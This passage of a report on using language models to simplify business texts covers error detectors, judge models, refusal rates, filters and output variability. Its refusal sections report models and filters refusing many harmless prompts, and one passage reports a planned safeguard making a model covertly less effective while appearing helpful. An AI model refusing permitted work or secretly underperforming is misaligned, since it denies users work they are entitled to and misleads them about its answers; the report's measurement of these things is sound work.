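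The simplest rule submitted by the SINAI team did almost exactly this. It had a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.95, but its scores imply that it marked only about 33 of the 330 sound sentences as error-free.

This trick does not improve a detector's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen spurious sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, however common the spurious sentences are. For a detector that only answers yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of spurious sentences it flags and the share of sound ones it clears. A detector that flags everything therefore scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Without the sources, no system in the contest scored above 0.70.

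| Detector | Had the source | F1 | AUROC | Spurious sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI's simplest rule | No | 0.95 | 0.55 | 100% | about 90% |
| Marturi and Elwazzan's classifier | No | 0.95 | 0.64 | 97% | about 69% |
| Their model judge | No | 0.86 | 0.70 | 78% | about 38% |
| Their model judge | Yes | 0.84 | 0.68 | 76% | about 40% |
| Their entailment model | Yes | 0.46 | 0.53 | 31% | about 25% |
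| AIIRLab's trained model | Yes | 0.99 | 0.95 | 99% | about 9% |

The last column is calculated from recall and AUROC, assuming the detectors gave yes-or-no answers, which fits the published precision figures. The model judge flagged about two in five sound sentences. Marturi and Elwazzan describe it as conservative but accurate because its precision with the source was 0.94. Flagging sentences at random would have given a precision of 0.90 on this test.

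AIIRLab's result is much stronger on both measures, but its model had learned to predict labels that a program produced by matching words. The organisers counted a sentence as spurious if more than 10% of its words could not be aligned with the source.

This rule would misjudge both a good and a bad rewrite of the insurance clause. The good simplification ("We will not pay for damage from leaking water unless you tell us in writing within 30 days of finding the damage") has 22 words, 11 of which do not appear in the clause, so it would count as spurious. A copy of the clause with "thirty" changed to "sixty" would count as sound, because only one word in 26, or 4%, is new.

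The rule also explains why 90% of the sentences counted as spurious, since rewriting a sentence in plainer words nearly always changes more than a tenth of its words. A detector with access to both texts can learn to reproduce a word count, so an F1 of 0.99 is weak evidence that it can find wrong deadlines. SINAI's improved rules, which had the highest AUROC when the source was available (0.98), exploited quirks of the data.

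### Tests on errors that people labelled

A second task in the same contest is more informative because people had labelled the errors. Systems had to name the kind of error in the 2,659 annotated sentences, 69% of which contained errors. The best F1 was 0.30 for information errors, such as contradicting the source, and 0.37 for simplification errors, such as dropping important content. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.30 would mean that the system found three in ten errors and that seven in ten of its flags were wrong. Systems were much better at recognising sentences with no error, for which the best F1 was 0.76.

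These low scores are partly due to the data. The teams trained their detectors on 42,392 sentences with artificial errors, which may not resemble real ones. Human annotators also barely agreed with one another about information errors, so no detector could have matched their labels closely.

Older detectors did little better on the easier question of whether a sentence contained any error. Vendeville and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.68 for FactCC, a classifier trained on artificial errors, while two question-answering checks scored 0.51 and 0.52, which is close to guessing. BERTScore, the similarity measure, scored 0.23, but reversing its answers would give 0.77, better than any detector in the test. This is probably because a sentence close to its source contains few changes that could have introduced errors.

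The 2026 contest used a fairer score, macro F1, which averages the F1 for flawed documents and the F1 for sound ones. If 90% of documents were flawed, flagging everything would score only 0.47, because the F1 for sound documents would be zero. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* reports that the best team, AIIR Lab, scored 0.82 and Writerslogic came second with 0.81. Although the tests are not directly comparable, 0.82 on this measure is more impressive than the previous year's 0.95.

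However, the contest covered only some hidden errors. Its five categories were leaked instructions, additions without support in the source, failed generation, repetition, and extra material that the source does support, so it did not cover omissions. In one of Writerslogic's models, the most useful clues included the share of a sentence's words that were not in the source and the sentence's position, since surplus material tends to come near the end of a document and to continue once it starts. Such clues could help to find an invented helpline number at the end of a letter, but dropping "in writing" adds no new words for software to detect.

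Writerslogic's detector also scored much higher on its development data (0.92) than on the final test (0.81). A detector tuned on a company's own letters therefore needs a final test on new ones, just as a prompt does.

### When errors are rare

A business that uses a good model will have a much lower error rate than any of these test sets. Suppose the theme park simplifies all 42,654 reviews and 1% of the outputs are wrong. Suppose also that its detector catches 90% of the wrong outputs and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. Xu and colleagues' trained classifier performed about as well, with 89.1% accuracy on a test set in which half the texts contained errors.

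| | Wrong outputs | Sound outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 384 | 4,223 | 4,607 |
| Not flagged | 43 | 38,004 | 38,047 |
| Total | 427 | 42,227 | 42,654 |

Only one flag in twelve is right. The detector is wrong about just a tenth of the sound outputs, but there are nearly a hundred times as many sound outputs as wrong ones. In general, if a share π of the outputs is wrong,

precision = (π × detection rate) / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

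The same detector therefore looks excellent or terrible depending on where a company tests it.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of flags that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in CLEF 2025) | 99% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.78 |
| 7.2% (any error in a radiology report) | 41% | 0.56 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.15 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 0.03 |

On a set like the one from CLEF 2025, this detector would score slightly below a program that flags everything. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) warns that in a pool where nearly all items are positive, "even a badly broken detector looks flawless". An operator therefore can't interpret a supplier's precision figure without knowing the share of errors in the supplier's test. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are more useful, because the operator can put them into the formula with its own error rate.

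*HALLMARK* (2026) applies this arithmetic to software that looks for invented citations in research papers. If 2% of citations are invented, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 are false alarms. When 1 to 2% are invented, even the best tool raises four or five false alarms for each invented citation it finds. At any given error rate, the share of flags that are right depends on how much more likely a detector is to flag a wrong output than a sound one. In the park example, it is nine times as likely. For half of the flags to be right at a 1% error rate, it would have to be 99 times as likely.

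False alarms, like errors, become more likely as a document gets longer. If a detector has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each correct sentence, it will raise at least one false alarm in 79% of error-free 15-sentence letters.

The park's detector is still useful. It flags 11% of the outputs, and these contain 90% of the 427 errors, whereas a random 11% would contain about 46. The error rate is 1% across all outputs but 0.11% among those it doesn't flag. So an operator can find hidden errors, at least when it has the source and someone willing to read twelve flagged outputs to find one real error.

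Detection is still an unsolved problem. The 90% is an average over different kinds of error, and the contests suggest that software is much better at finding added material than at finding lost or altered meaning. A detector could have a good average if it caught every invented sentence but only a third of the dropped conditions, even though dropped conditions are the errors that cost an insurer most.

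Detectors also transfer poorly between settings. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that a detector trained on data in which 96% of the examples contained hallucinations flagged too much on other data, while one trained on data with few hallucinations flagged too little. A detector trained on the CLEF 2025 sentences would probably give a company too many false alarms. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested detectors on small language models and found that the best detector for one model family was not reliably the best for another. A company that changes its model should therefore retest its detector.

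### Asking another model

Model judges are the easiest detectors to set up, since they need a prompt instead of thousands of labelled examples. Some evidence suggests that they work on simplified text. *German4All* (2025), which presents a collection of German texts rewritten for different reading levels, found that a judge's reports of added information correlated with human labels of hallucination, and used the judge to filter the collection. But the correlation doesn't show how many errors the judge missed.

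*Averaging Bias* (2026) gives error rates for software judges, though on summaries rather than simplifications. A human annotator checked 492 sentences against their sources. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the worst disagreed on up to 29%. Even 10% is a lot when errors are rare. If only 1% of sentences are wrong, at most one of those ten percentage points can be missed errors, and at least nine must be false alarms.

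Both of these judges are fairly small, and stronger ones should do better, but they may still miss the same errors as the model that wrote the text. Suppose a model simplifying a policy wrongly writes that "escape of water" covers a flooding river. A judge that interprets the term the same way will not flag the error. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes this danger for clinical text, where a GPT judge may give high scores to GPT outputs because neither model detects the error.

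Using a judge from a different company may only partly help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. The most accurate models may therefore be the least independent judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), a study of newer models, suggests that changing supplier helps less than one might hope. The researchers asked model judges to pick the better of two answers, compared their choices with trusted labels, and measured how far their mistakes coincided, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical mistakes. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

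Shared mistakes also weaken votes among several judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly in 91 to 93% of cases. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three judges with 92% accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single judge. All three models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would by chance.

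Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges. For n judges whose mistakes have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For these three, the correlation ρ is 0.56, so the effective number of independent votes is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4. A panel of ten judges built from five smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21, equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Combining strong and weak models gave more independent votes, but the largest mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a model built specially for grading, and the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

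Statistical corrections can recover some of the loss. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of a text from other things that sway many judges at once, such as its length. In one test, on simplified sentences that people had rated on a 100-point scale, a majority vote among small judge models missed the human ratings by 31.2 points on average. The correction reduced this to 27.6 points, which is still too large an error for an insurer to rely on the ratings when approving letters.

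None of these studies measured how often a leading model of late 2026 misses a changed deadline in a simplified letter. Choosing between two answers is a different task, and a judge should catch some errors more easily than the mistakes models share would suggest. A model that writes "60" for "thirty" has probably made a slip, and a judge that compares the two texts is not especially likely to repeat it. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem when the first model has misunderstood the source, because the judge may misunderstand it in the same way.

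An operator can measure how accurate its own judge is. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples, and some of their methods need only about 100. An insurer can also plant errors in letters, as it would to test human judges. If the model flags 45 out of 50, its true detection rate for such errors is probably between 78% and 97%. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a separate, larger test on sound letters. To show that the rate is below 1%, the judge would have to review 300 of them without flagging any.

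## How predictable refusals and outputs are

Bard refused to simplify four harmless reviews, which left no output for a detector to check. Mboli and colleagues noticed that right after a refusal, Bard would correctly simplify a slightly different review. A company can plan for refusals only if they recur, but the researchers apparently sent each review only once, so their study can't show whether Bard would have refused the same four again.

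### Why models refuse harmless text

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests. Many such requests share certain words, and a model can learn to react to the words instead of the danger. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a routine question about stopping a computer program but resembles a question about killing a snake. Stronger training against harmful requests can make a model refuse more harmless ones like this. An insurer's model might likewise refuse to process a claim letter that describes an assault or an overdose.

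Providers also run content filters, separate programs that examine the request or the finished answer. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 mostly harmless prompts from ten public test collections to six models in August 2026, and counted filter blocks and model refusals separately. Anthropic's filter stopped 794 of the prompts meant for Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. OpenAI's filter stopped 146 prompts for GPT-5.6 sol, and Google's stopped 38 and 19 for two Gemini models. No filter stopped any prompt sent to Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5, so an operator that switches between two models from the same provider may also be switching filters.

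Offensive or personal material in the source can also make a model's output fail, and a company cannot control what its customers write. In a now-dated study, *LFOSum*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2024) asked models to summarise about 1,500 guest reviews for each of 500 hotels. Gemini 1.5 Flash produced valid summaries for only 372 hotels and left parts of the others empty. Nayeem and Rafiei blame Google's safety mechanism. They quote a review that called a manager "an African middle-aged man who was irresponsible and harsh", and spam containing a phone number. Turning off the safety filters did not solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku produced usable summaries for all 500 hotels.

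The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini. The reviews averaged 207,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per hotel, more than either of the other models could accept. Nayeem and Rafiei left out the oldest reviews when a set was too long, so Gemini probably received offensive reviews that the others did not. Longer inputs are also more likely to contain a rare trigger. If one review in 5,000 sets off a safety mechanism, about 26% of batches of 1,500 reviews will contain at least one, which is close to Gemini's failure rate.

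The reviews alone don't explain the failures, though. When the prompt also specified how many good and bad points to list, Gemini produced valid summaries of the same hotels in 495 cases. Nayeem and Rafiei think it selected safer content with that prompt. An operator that gets unexplained refusals should therefore try a different prompt before blaming its customers' language.

Such refusals can also bias a company's statistics. If the theme park drops every review that a model refuses, the dropped reviews may be mostly complaints about staff conduct, injuries or discrimination, which are the ones a manager most needs to see.

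### Refusal rates in 2026

Researchers measure needless refusal with prompts that look dangerous but are harmless. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes the two best-known collections: XSTest, which has 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts in ten categories. A judge model then labels each reply. The OR-Bench labels, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also uses, are direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal. Both kinds of refusal count towards the refusal rate.

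Jordan's tests included XSTest, the 1,319 prompts of OR-Bench-Hard, and the newer FalseReject collection. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refusals by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, including filter blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
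| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The rows for the other five models exclude filter blocks, which were much rarer for them. Current models perform almost perfectly on XSTest but still refuse many prompts in the harder collections. A supplier could therefore quote a refusal rate of 0.8% or 26.3% for GPT-5.6 sol, depending on the test.

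In its July 2026 system card, a report on the tests of a new model, Anthropic puts Opus 5's rate of needless refusal among the lowest of any recent model. Jordan's figures for the model alone are consistent with this, but customers get the model and the filter together. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter accounted for nearly three quarters of the unanswered prompts.

Anthropic has since released newer models with stricter filters. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In the September system card for version 5.1, Anthropic says that Fable's filters will still block some harmless requests. They raise fewer false alarms than they did when Fable 5 launched, but they are still more likely to block a request than Opus 5's filters.

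A company can't use any of these rates to predict how often a model will refuse its documents. The researchers chose prompts that might provoke refusals, and many of the prompts ask for something new, whereas simplification rewords existing text. Among the refused prompts to which Jordan's two classifiers gave the same label, 91.7% asked for something usable, such as a procedure, a script or a template. When Jordan had 265 such requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, 263 were no longer refused.

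Simplifying a hotel review or a policy clause is closer to explaining than to giving instructions, so refusals should be much rarer than in the harder collections. Refusals may be more likely for pesticide labels and laboratory procedures, because their simplified versions are still instructions.

Evidence from business fields is scarce. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* is the first systematic study of needless refusal in legal work that its researchers know of. It tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers and found that appeals to legal authority could increase refusals. It also cites a cybersecurity study in which explicit authorisation had the same effect. An insurer therefore can't assume that telling a model "I work in the claims department" will make it less likely to refuse.

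### How a program recognises a refusal

Providers now label many refusals, but the label may depend on how the request is sent. When Anthropic's filter flagged a request to Fable 5, the company's own apps passed it to Opus 4.8, which answered it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. A program using the API received a refusal and no text, unless the operator had enabled a fallback. A company could therefore approve one model in an acceptance test and later receive text from another without noticing.

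Some safeguards have given users no signal. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's plan to make Fable less effective at developing rival language models while it still appeared to respond helpfully. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It then reversed the decision and promised that flagged API requests would return a reason. Simplifying customer letters was very unlikely to trigger this safeguard, but if it had, no status code or label would have shown it.

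An empty answer can result from a filter or a length limit. Google's filter sometimes returned nothing when Jordan used a Gemini model as a judge. Some models reason before they answer, and the hidden reasoning counts towards the length limit. In Jordan's tests, GPT-5.6 sol needed a limit above 1,024 tokens to return any visible text, and GPT-5 mini needed one above 2,048. An operator that sets a 200-token limit for a one-sentence review could get a series of blanks and mistake them for refusals. The label giving the reason the text ended should show whether the filter or the limit was responsible.

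A polite refusal in ordinary prose, like Bard's, is harder to detect because it may have no label. A program can search for typical phrases such as "I'm not able to assist", and *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology prompts, does this in the first 600 characters of each reply. But Jordan found that searching for typical opening phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, which tended to open its refusals conversationally, the search found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, so the search missed at least 39% of the refusals.

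The program could also wrongly classify a faithfully simplified review as a refusal. For example, a guest may complain that reception was "unable to help", and the simplified version may repeat those words.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

Even when a model answers every time, it may not give the same answer. A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If z_i is the score of token i, then

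probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose "very" has a score of 2, "extremely" has a score of 1 and nothing else is in the running. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "very" 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. At 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

A temperature of 0 should therefore produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

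Providers process requests from many customers in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the computers are, and the software may split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores at different times of day. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

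Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates the effect with a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the parts of the software that depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

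The replacement slows a model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two versions that give repeatable outputs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a program for running models. Such versions help a company that runs its own model, but a customer who uses one through an API can't change the provider's software.

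Hosted models on their default settings vary much more. Jordan compared pairs of replies that each model gave to the same question in the same situation. GPT-5.6 sol's replies were identical in 23.3% of pairs and GPT-5 mini's in 6.9%. The figure was below 0.7% for each of the other seven models in that experiment.

Outputs can differ in wording and still both be true, as with "Queens, New York" and "New York City". But in the insurance clause, one run might keep "in writing" and the next might drop it. An insurer can avoid this for its standard clauses by generating each one once, having someone check it and storing the approved text. This doesn't work for letters that are new every day. Exact repeatability wouldn't make those letters correct, because a model that drops "in writing" would drop it every time.

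### Testing whether refusals are random

A tester can check whether a refusal is random by sending the same text to the same model many times, each time in a new conversation with nothing else changed. A mixture of answers and refusals means chance plays a part. If the model refuses every time, the cause is probably in the text, the prompt or the filter, even if nobody can identify it exactly.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran this experiment on four small open models with 876 harmful prompts. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. At a temperature of 0, it changed for 5 to 12%, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

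The changes were concentrated in borderline cases. For 89% of the prompts about copyright, fewer than 16 of one model's 20 replies agreed, but no prompt about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen's models were small and the prompts were harmful, so these percentages don't apply to customer letters, but they suggest that chance matters most when a request is close to the limit of what a model will do.

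Jordan's results on larger commercial models are more relevant. Jordan sent each refused prompt, except the deliberately harmful ones, to the same model four more times. GPT-5.6 sol gave a mixture of answers and refusals to only 1.9% of these prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 15.0%. The other four models fell between these figures. Most refusals therefore seem consistent.

The true share of random refusals could be considerably higher. Jordan's judges disagreed most about borderline replies, and under the most permissive way of counting, between 22 and 35% of the prompts produced mixed results. Four attempts are also too few to detect a rare exception. If a model refuses a text with probability r, the chance that all four attempts have the same outcome is

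r⁴ + (1 − r)⁴

A text that a model refuses nine times in ten has a 66% chance of looking perfectly consistent. An operator that wants to know how a model handles a particular kind of letter should test such a letter at least 20 times.

Once an operator knows that a refusal is consistent, it can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as removing a phone number or rewording the prompt. A log of past refusals is likely to be a better guide than asking the model. When Jordan asked Opus 5 to write questions that it would refuse, it refused only 22.5% of them at least once in four attempts. The figure was 70% for questions written by GPT-5.6 sol, which had been shown examples of questions that Opus 5 refused and questions that it answered.

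Some refusals that look random may depend on the order of requests. On prompts from the public collections, an earlier refusal of a different request in the same conversation lowered the chance of an answer by about 6 to 28 percentage points for all five models with at least 20 prompts to compare. If a program sends hundreds of reviews through one long conversation, a single offensive review could cause refusals of the harmless ones after it. Starting a new conversation for each review prevents this.

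Mboli and colleagues were therefore right that a person can't reliably predict which harmless texts a model will refuse, but the refusals aren't necessarily random. Bard's correct answer to a slightly different review could be due to the new text or to chance, since both the text and the random draw had changed. With current models, an operator can measure how often its own documents are refused and check which refusals recur, as long as the model doesn't change.

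### When the model or its filter changes

Providers often update models, and the name a program uses to request a model may stay the same. A dated name such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" refers to a fixed version, but only one of the nine models in Jordan's main experiment had such a name. Anyone who repeats the tests on the other eight will be testing whatever version the provider is running at the time.

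A new version can refuse more harmless requests even if it is better overall. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. New versions also arrive quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, about two months after the system card for Fable 5.1.

Filters can change while the model stays the same. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. A company that simplifies medical leaflets would have welcomed the change, but any refusal rate it had measured in July would have been out of date.

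A model can also become unavailable. Providers retire old models, which forces customers to move to a new one and test again. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records a more sudden loss of access on 12 June 2026, when a US export-control directive led to the suspension of both models. Fable 5 was back in use by early August.

Ordinary outages are shorter. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. That hardly matters to a park that simplifies reviews overnight, but it could delay an insurer's letters past a legal deadline.

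## What checks and human review remove

An operator can't prevent outages or stop a provider from changing its filter, but it can decide how its own program responds. It can also add controls against greetings, invented sentences and lost deadlines. The first controls applied to an output take little effort, and each removes almost all failures of one kind. Later controls take more effort and remove only some of the hidden errors.

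### The connection, the format and refusals

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official interface and dated model version | Lost logins, blocked accounts, unannounced model updates | Changes to the filter, retirement of the model | A fee per request, a new test when the version retires |
| Retries with growing delays | Brief outages and rate limits | Bad keys, unpaid bills, long outages | Waiting time |
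| Fixed output format | Alternative versions, surplus labels | Anything wrong inside the text field | Some answers to request again |
| Rules for refusals and greetings | Refusals and chat stored as simplified text | Unusual wordings | Staff time for refused texts |

An official interface would probably have prevented most of the 827 response errors in the Bard study. Companies can now buy access to every leading model through such an interface. Using a dated version keeps the model the same between acceptance tests. The program should also record which model answered each request, because some services pass a blocked request to a different model.

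A retry works only if the cause of the failure has gone away, so programs usually double the wait before each new attempt, for example from one second to two, four and eight. They also add a small random delay so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once. If requests failed independently at the Bard study's rate of 24.9%, two retries would leave only 1.5% unanswered (0.249³). But failures usually come in runs, and retrying can't fix some causes, such as an expired login.

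Format rules can determine whether a model's output is usable. In *AIIRLab Systems for CLEF 2025 SimpleText*, Largey, Wu and Mansouri (2025) describe a model that surrounded its simplifications with so much other text that the team did not submit them. Another model kept repeating its instructions and the source before it answered. The team told it to begin its answer with "Simplification:", and a short program then deleted everything before that word. This doesn't remove comments after the simplification. Removing those requires a closing marker or a structured format.

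An operator can search for phrases typical of leftover chat. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* describes a list of more than 40 patterns, including "Great question" and "hope this helps", which the team's detector used as clues. A visitor's review can contain such phrases too, so a program should check that a phrase is missing from the source before deleting it. The same check prevents "reception was unable to help" from being counted as a refusal when it is faithful to the source.

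The program can resend a refused text once in a new conversation and then pass it to an employee. At Bard's refusal rate, the theme park would have about 68 such reviews in the full set. If each takes an employee two minutes, they would take a little over two hours in total.

### Comparing details with the source

A program can compare numbers, names and negations in the source and the output without using a language model. For numbers, it converts words and digits to one form, so that "thirty" matches "30". It then flags any number in the output that is not in the source, and any number the operator wants to keep that is missing from the output. In the water damage clause, this would catch a change from 30 days to 60 every time.

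Negations are harder to check automatically. "We will not pay unless you tell us in writing" and "We will pay only if you tell us in writing" set the same condition, but the second contains neither "not" nor "unless", so a program that counts such words would raise a false alarm. A program that compares names would also raise one when a good simplification replaces "the insured" with "you".

None of the three comparisons would detect the loss of "in writing". An insurer knows which conditions its policies contain, so it can add that phrase to a list of phrases that the simplified text must keep. The theme park can't make such a list for reviews, because visitors can write about anything.

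An operator can also put these rules into the prompt. One prompt in *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025), an entry in a Spanish plain-language contest, includes instructions to keep dates as they are and not to change "2000 people" to "many people". The model can still break these rules, so the program should check the numbers too. The check takes a fraction of a second, and most of the work is deciding on exceptions, such as confidence intervals that an operator deletes on purpose.

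### Several candidates and a rule for choosing

A model that samples its words at random may write a good simplification on one attempt and a poor one on the next. The Writerslogic team therefore had GPT-4o-mini simplify each sentence five times, at temperatures from 0 to 1. A program scored the five candidates and kept the best. The score had four parts:

- the share of the source's words that the candidate keeps (weight 0.40);
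- its length, with full marks for 55 to 85% of the source's length (0.25);
- how much shorter its words are on average (0.20);
- the share of its words that appear on a list of 40 common in medical plain-language summaries, such as "people" and "treatment" (0.15).

No part of the score measures whether the candidate is true. We can work out the first three parts for the water damage clause, which has 26 words, 23 of them different. The vocabulary part would probably add little to any of these candidates' scores.

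| Candidate | Source words kept | Length | Shorter words | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will not pay for damage from leaking water unless you tell us in writing within 30 days of finding the damage." | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.457 |
| "We will not pay for damage from leaking water unless you tell us within 60 days of finding the damage." | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.459 |
| "The insurer is not liable for loss from escape of water unless the insured gives notice within sixty days of the damage." | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.566 |

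The faithful version scores lowest. The second candidate scores slightly higher because dropping "in writing" reduces the average word length. The third is wrong and hard to read, but it scores highest by a wide margin because it copies so much of the source.

The team later used the same method with Claude Sonnet 4 and got a SARI of 47.43, the highest of any sentence-level entry in the contest. SARI also measures word overlap, so it can't show that the selected sentences were accurate. If 2% of candidates are wrong and the selection rule doesn't account for accuracy, about 2% of the selected sentences will be wrong too, and the process will cost roughly five times as much.

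Multiple candidates would be more useful for finding disagreements. If four give a deadline of 30 days and one gives 60, a program can discard the odd one out or alert a person. This catches random slips but not a misreading that the model repeats in all five.

### Tying the output to the source

At CLEF 2025, Vendeville and colleagues asked teams to submit pairs of simplifications, one made with precautions against unsupported content and one without. Only two teams took part, and they used different methods.

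Marturi and Elwazzan added a revision pass. After one model had simplified a text, they gave Llama 3.3 the result and the source, with instructions to correct fabrications and contradictions and to return the text unchanged if nothing was wrong.

In their first request, Largey and colleagues gave Llama 3 the sentence with its surrounding paragraph and told it to ground the simplification in that paragraph. In a second version, a detector checked each answer and sent it back up to five times if it looked spurious.

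The shares of words and the reading grades in the table come from 37 medical abstracts, and the counts of extra sentences come from the whole test set. The reading grade estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs, based on the length of words and sentences.

| System | Added words | Source words deleted | Reading grade | Inputs with an extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marturi and Elwazzan, summary method | 31% | 70% | 9.6 | 538 of 666 |
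| The same with revision | 23% | 48% | 12.7 | 504 of 666 |
| Marturi and Elwazzan, planning method | 18% | 70% | 7.8 | 206 of 9,160 |
| The same with revision | 18% | 31% | 12.9 | 477 of 9,160 |
| Largey and colleagues, no precautions | 9% | 25% | 11.4 | 394 of 9,160 |
| Grounding prompt | 13% | 53% | 11.0 | 17 of 9,160 |
| Grounding prompt and detector | 13% | 53% | 11.2 | 15 of 9,160 |

Revision cut the share of added words from 31% to 23% for the summary method, and from 24% to 19% on a larger set of 217 abstracts. For Largey and colleagues, the share rose from 9% to 13%, and from 10% to 11% or 12% on the larger set. Vendeville and colleagues write that the runs without precautions had the most additions, but this is true only for the summary method.

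The count of extra sentences gives the opposite result. Largey and colleagues' precautions nearly eliminated them, while revision more than doubled them for the planning method. The two measures can differ because a faithful rewording adds new words without adding a sentence. Extra sentences are closer to what an operator fears, but the software counted them only by finding text left over after it matched the output to the source.

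The grounding instruction may explain little of Largey and colleagues' improvement. Their comparison system was a different Llama model that the team had trained further, and that training seems to have made it worse, since a version without it scored much higher on SARI. The detector, with its five attempts, removed only two more of the extra sentences than the prompt did. An operator should therefore try a better prompt before paying for a loop of checks.

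The precautions also changed the text readers would get. Largey and colleagues' grounded systems deleted twice as many of the source's words, which makes it more likely that conditions in the source are lost. Revision put source words back, which made the text three to five school grades harder to read. A reader who needed simplification might gain little from a version at grade 12.7.

Marturi and Elwazzan conclude that revised texts are more accurate but often more complex. Their evidence for the added complexity is stronger, because they infer accuracy largely from higher BLEU scores, which also rise when a system copies more of the source. None of these figures measures whether reversed findings or wrong numbers became rarer.

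### Checking a list of facts

Detectors are better at finding added material than omissions, so an operator needs a different check for lost conditions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges could check clinical notes that software drafts from recorded consultations. They removed a known fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then gave the judges the transcript and the note.

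The judges scored the flawed note below the correct version in 79 to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when something had been omitted. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not make the judges usable.

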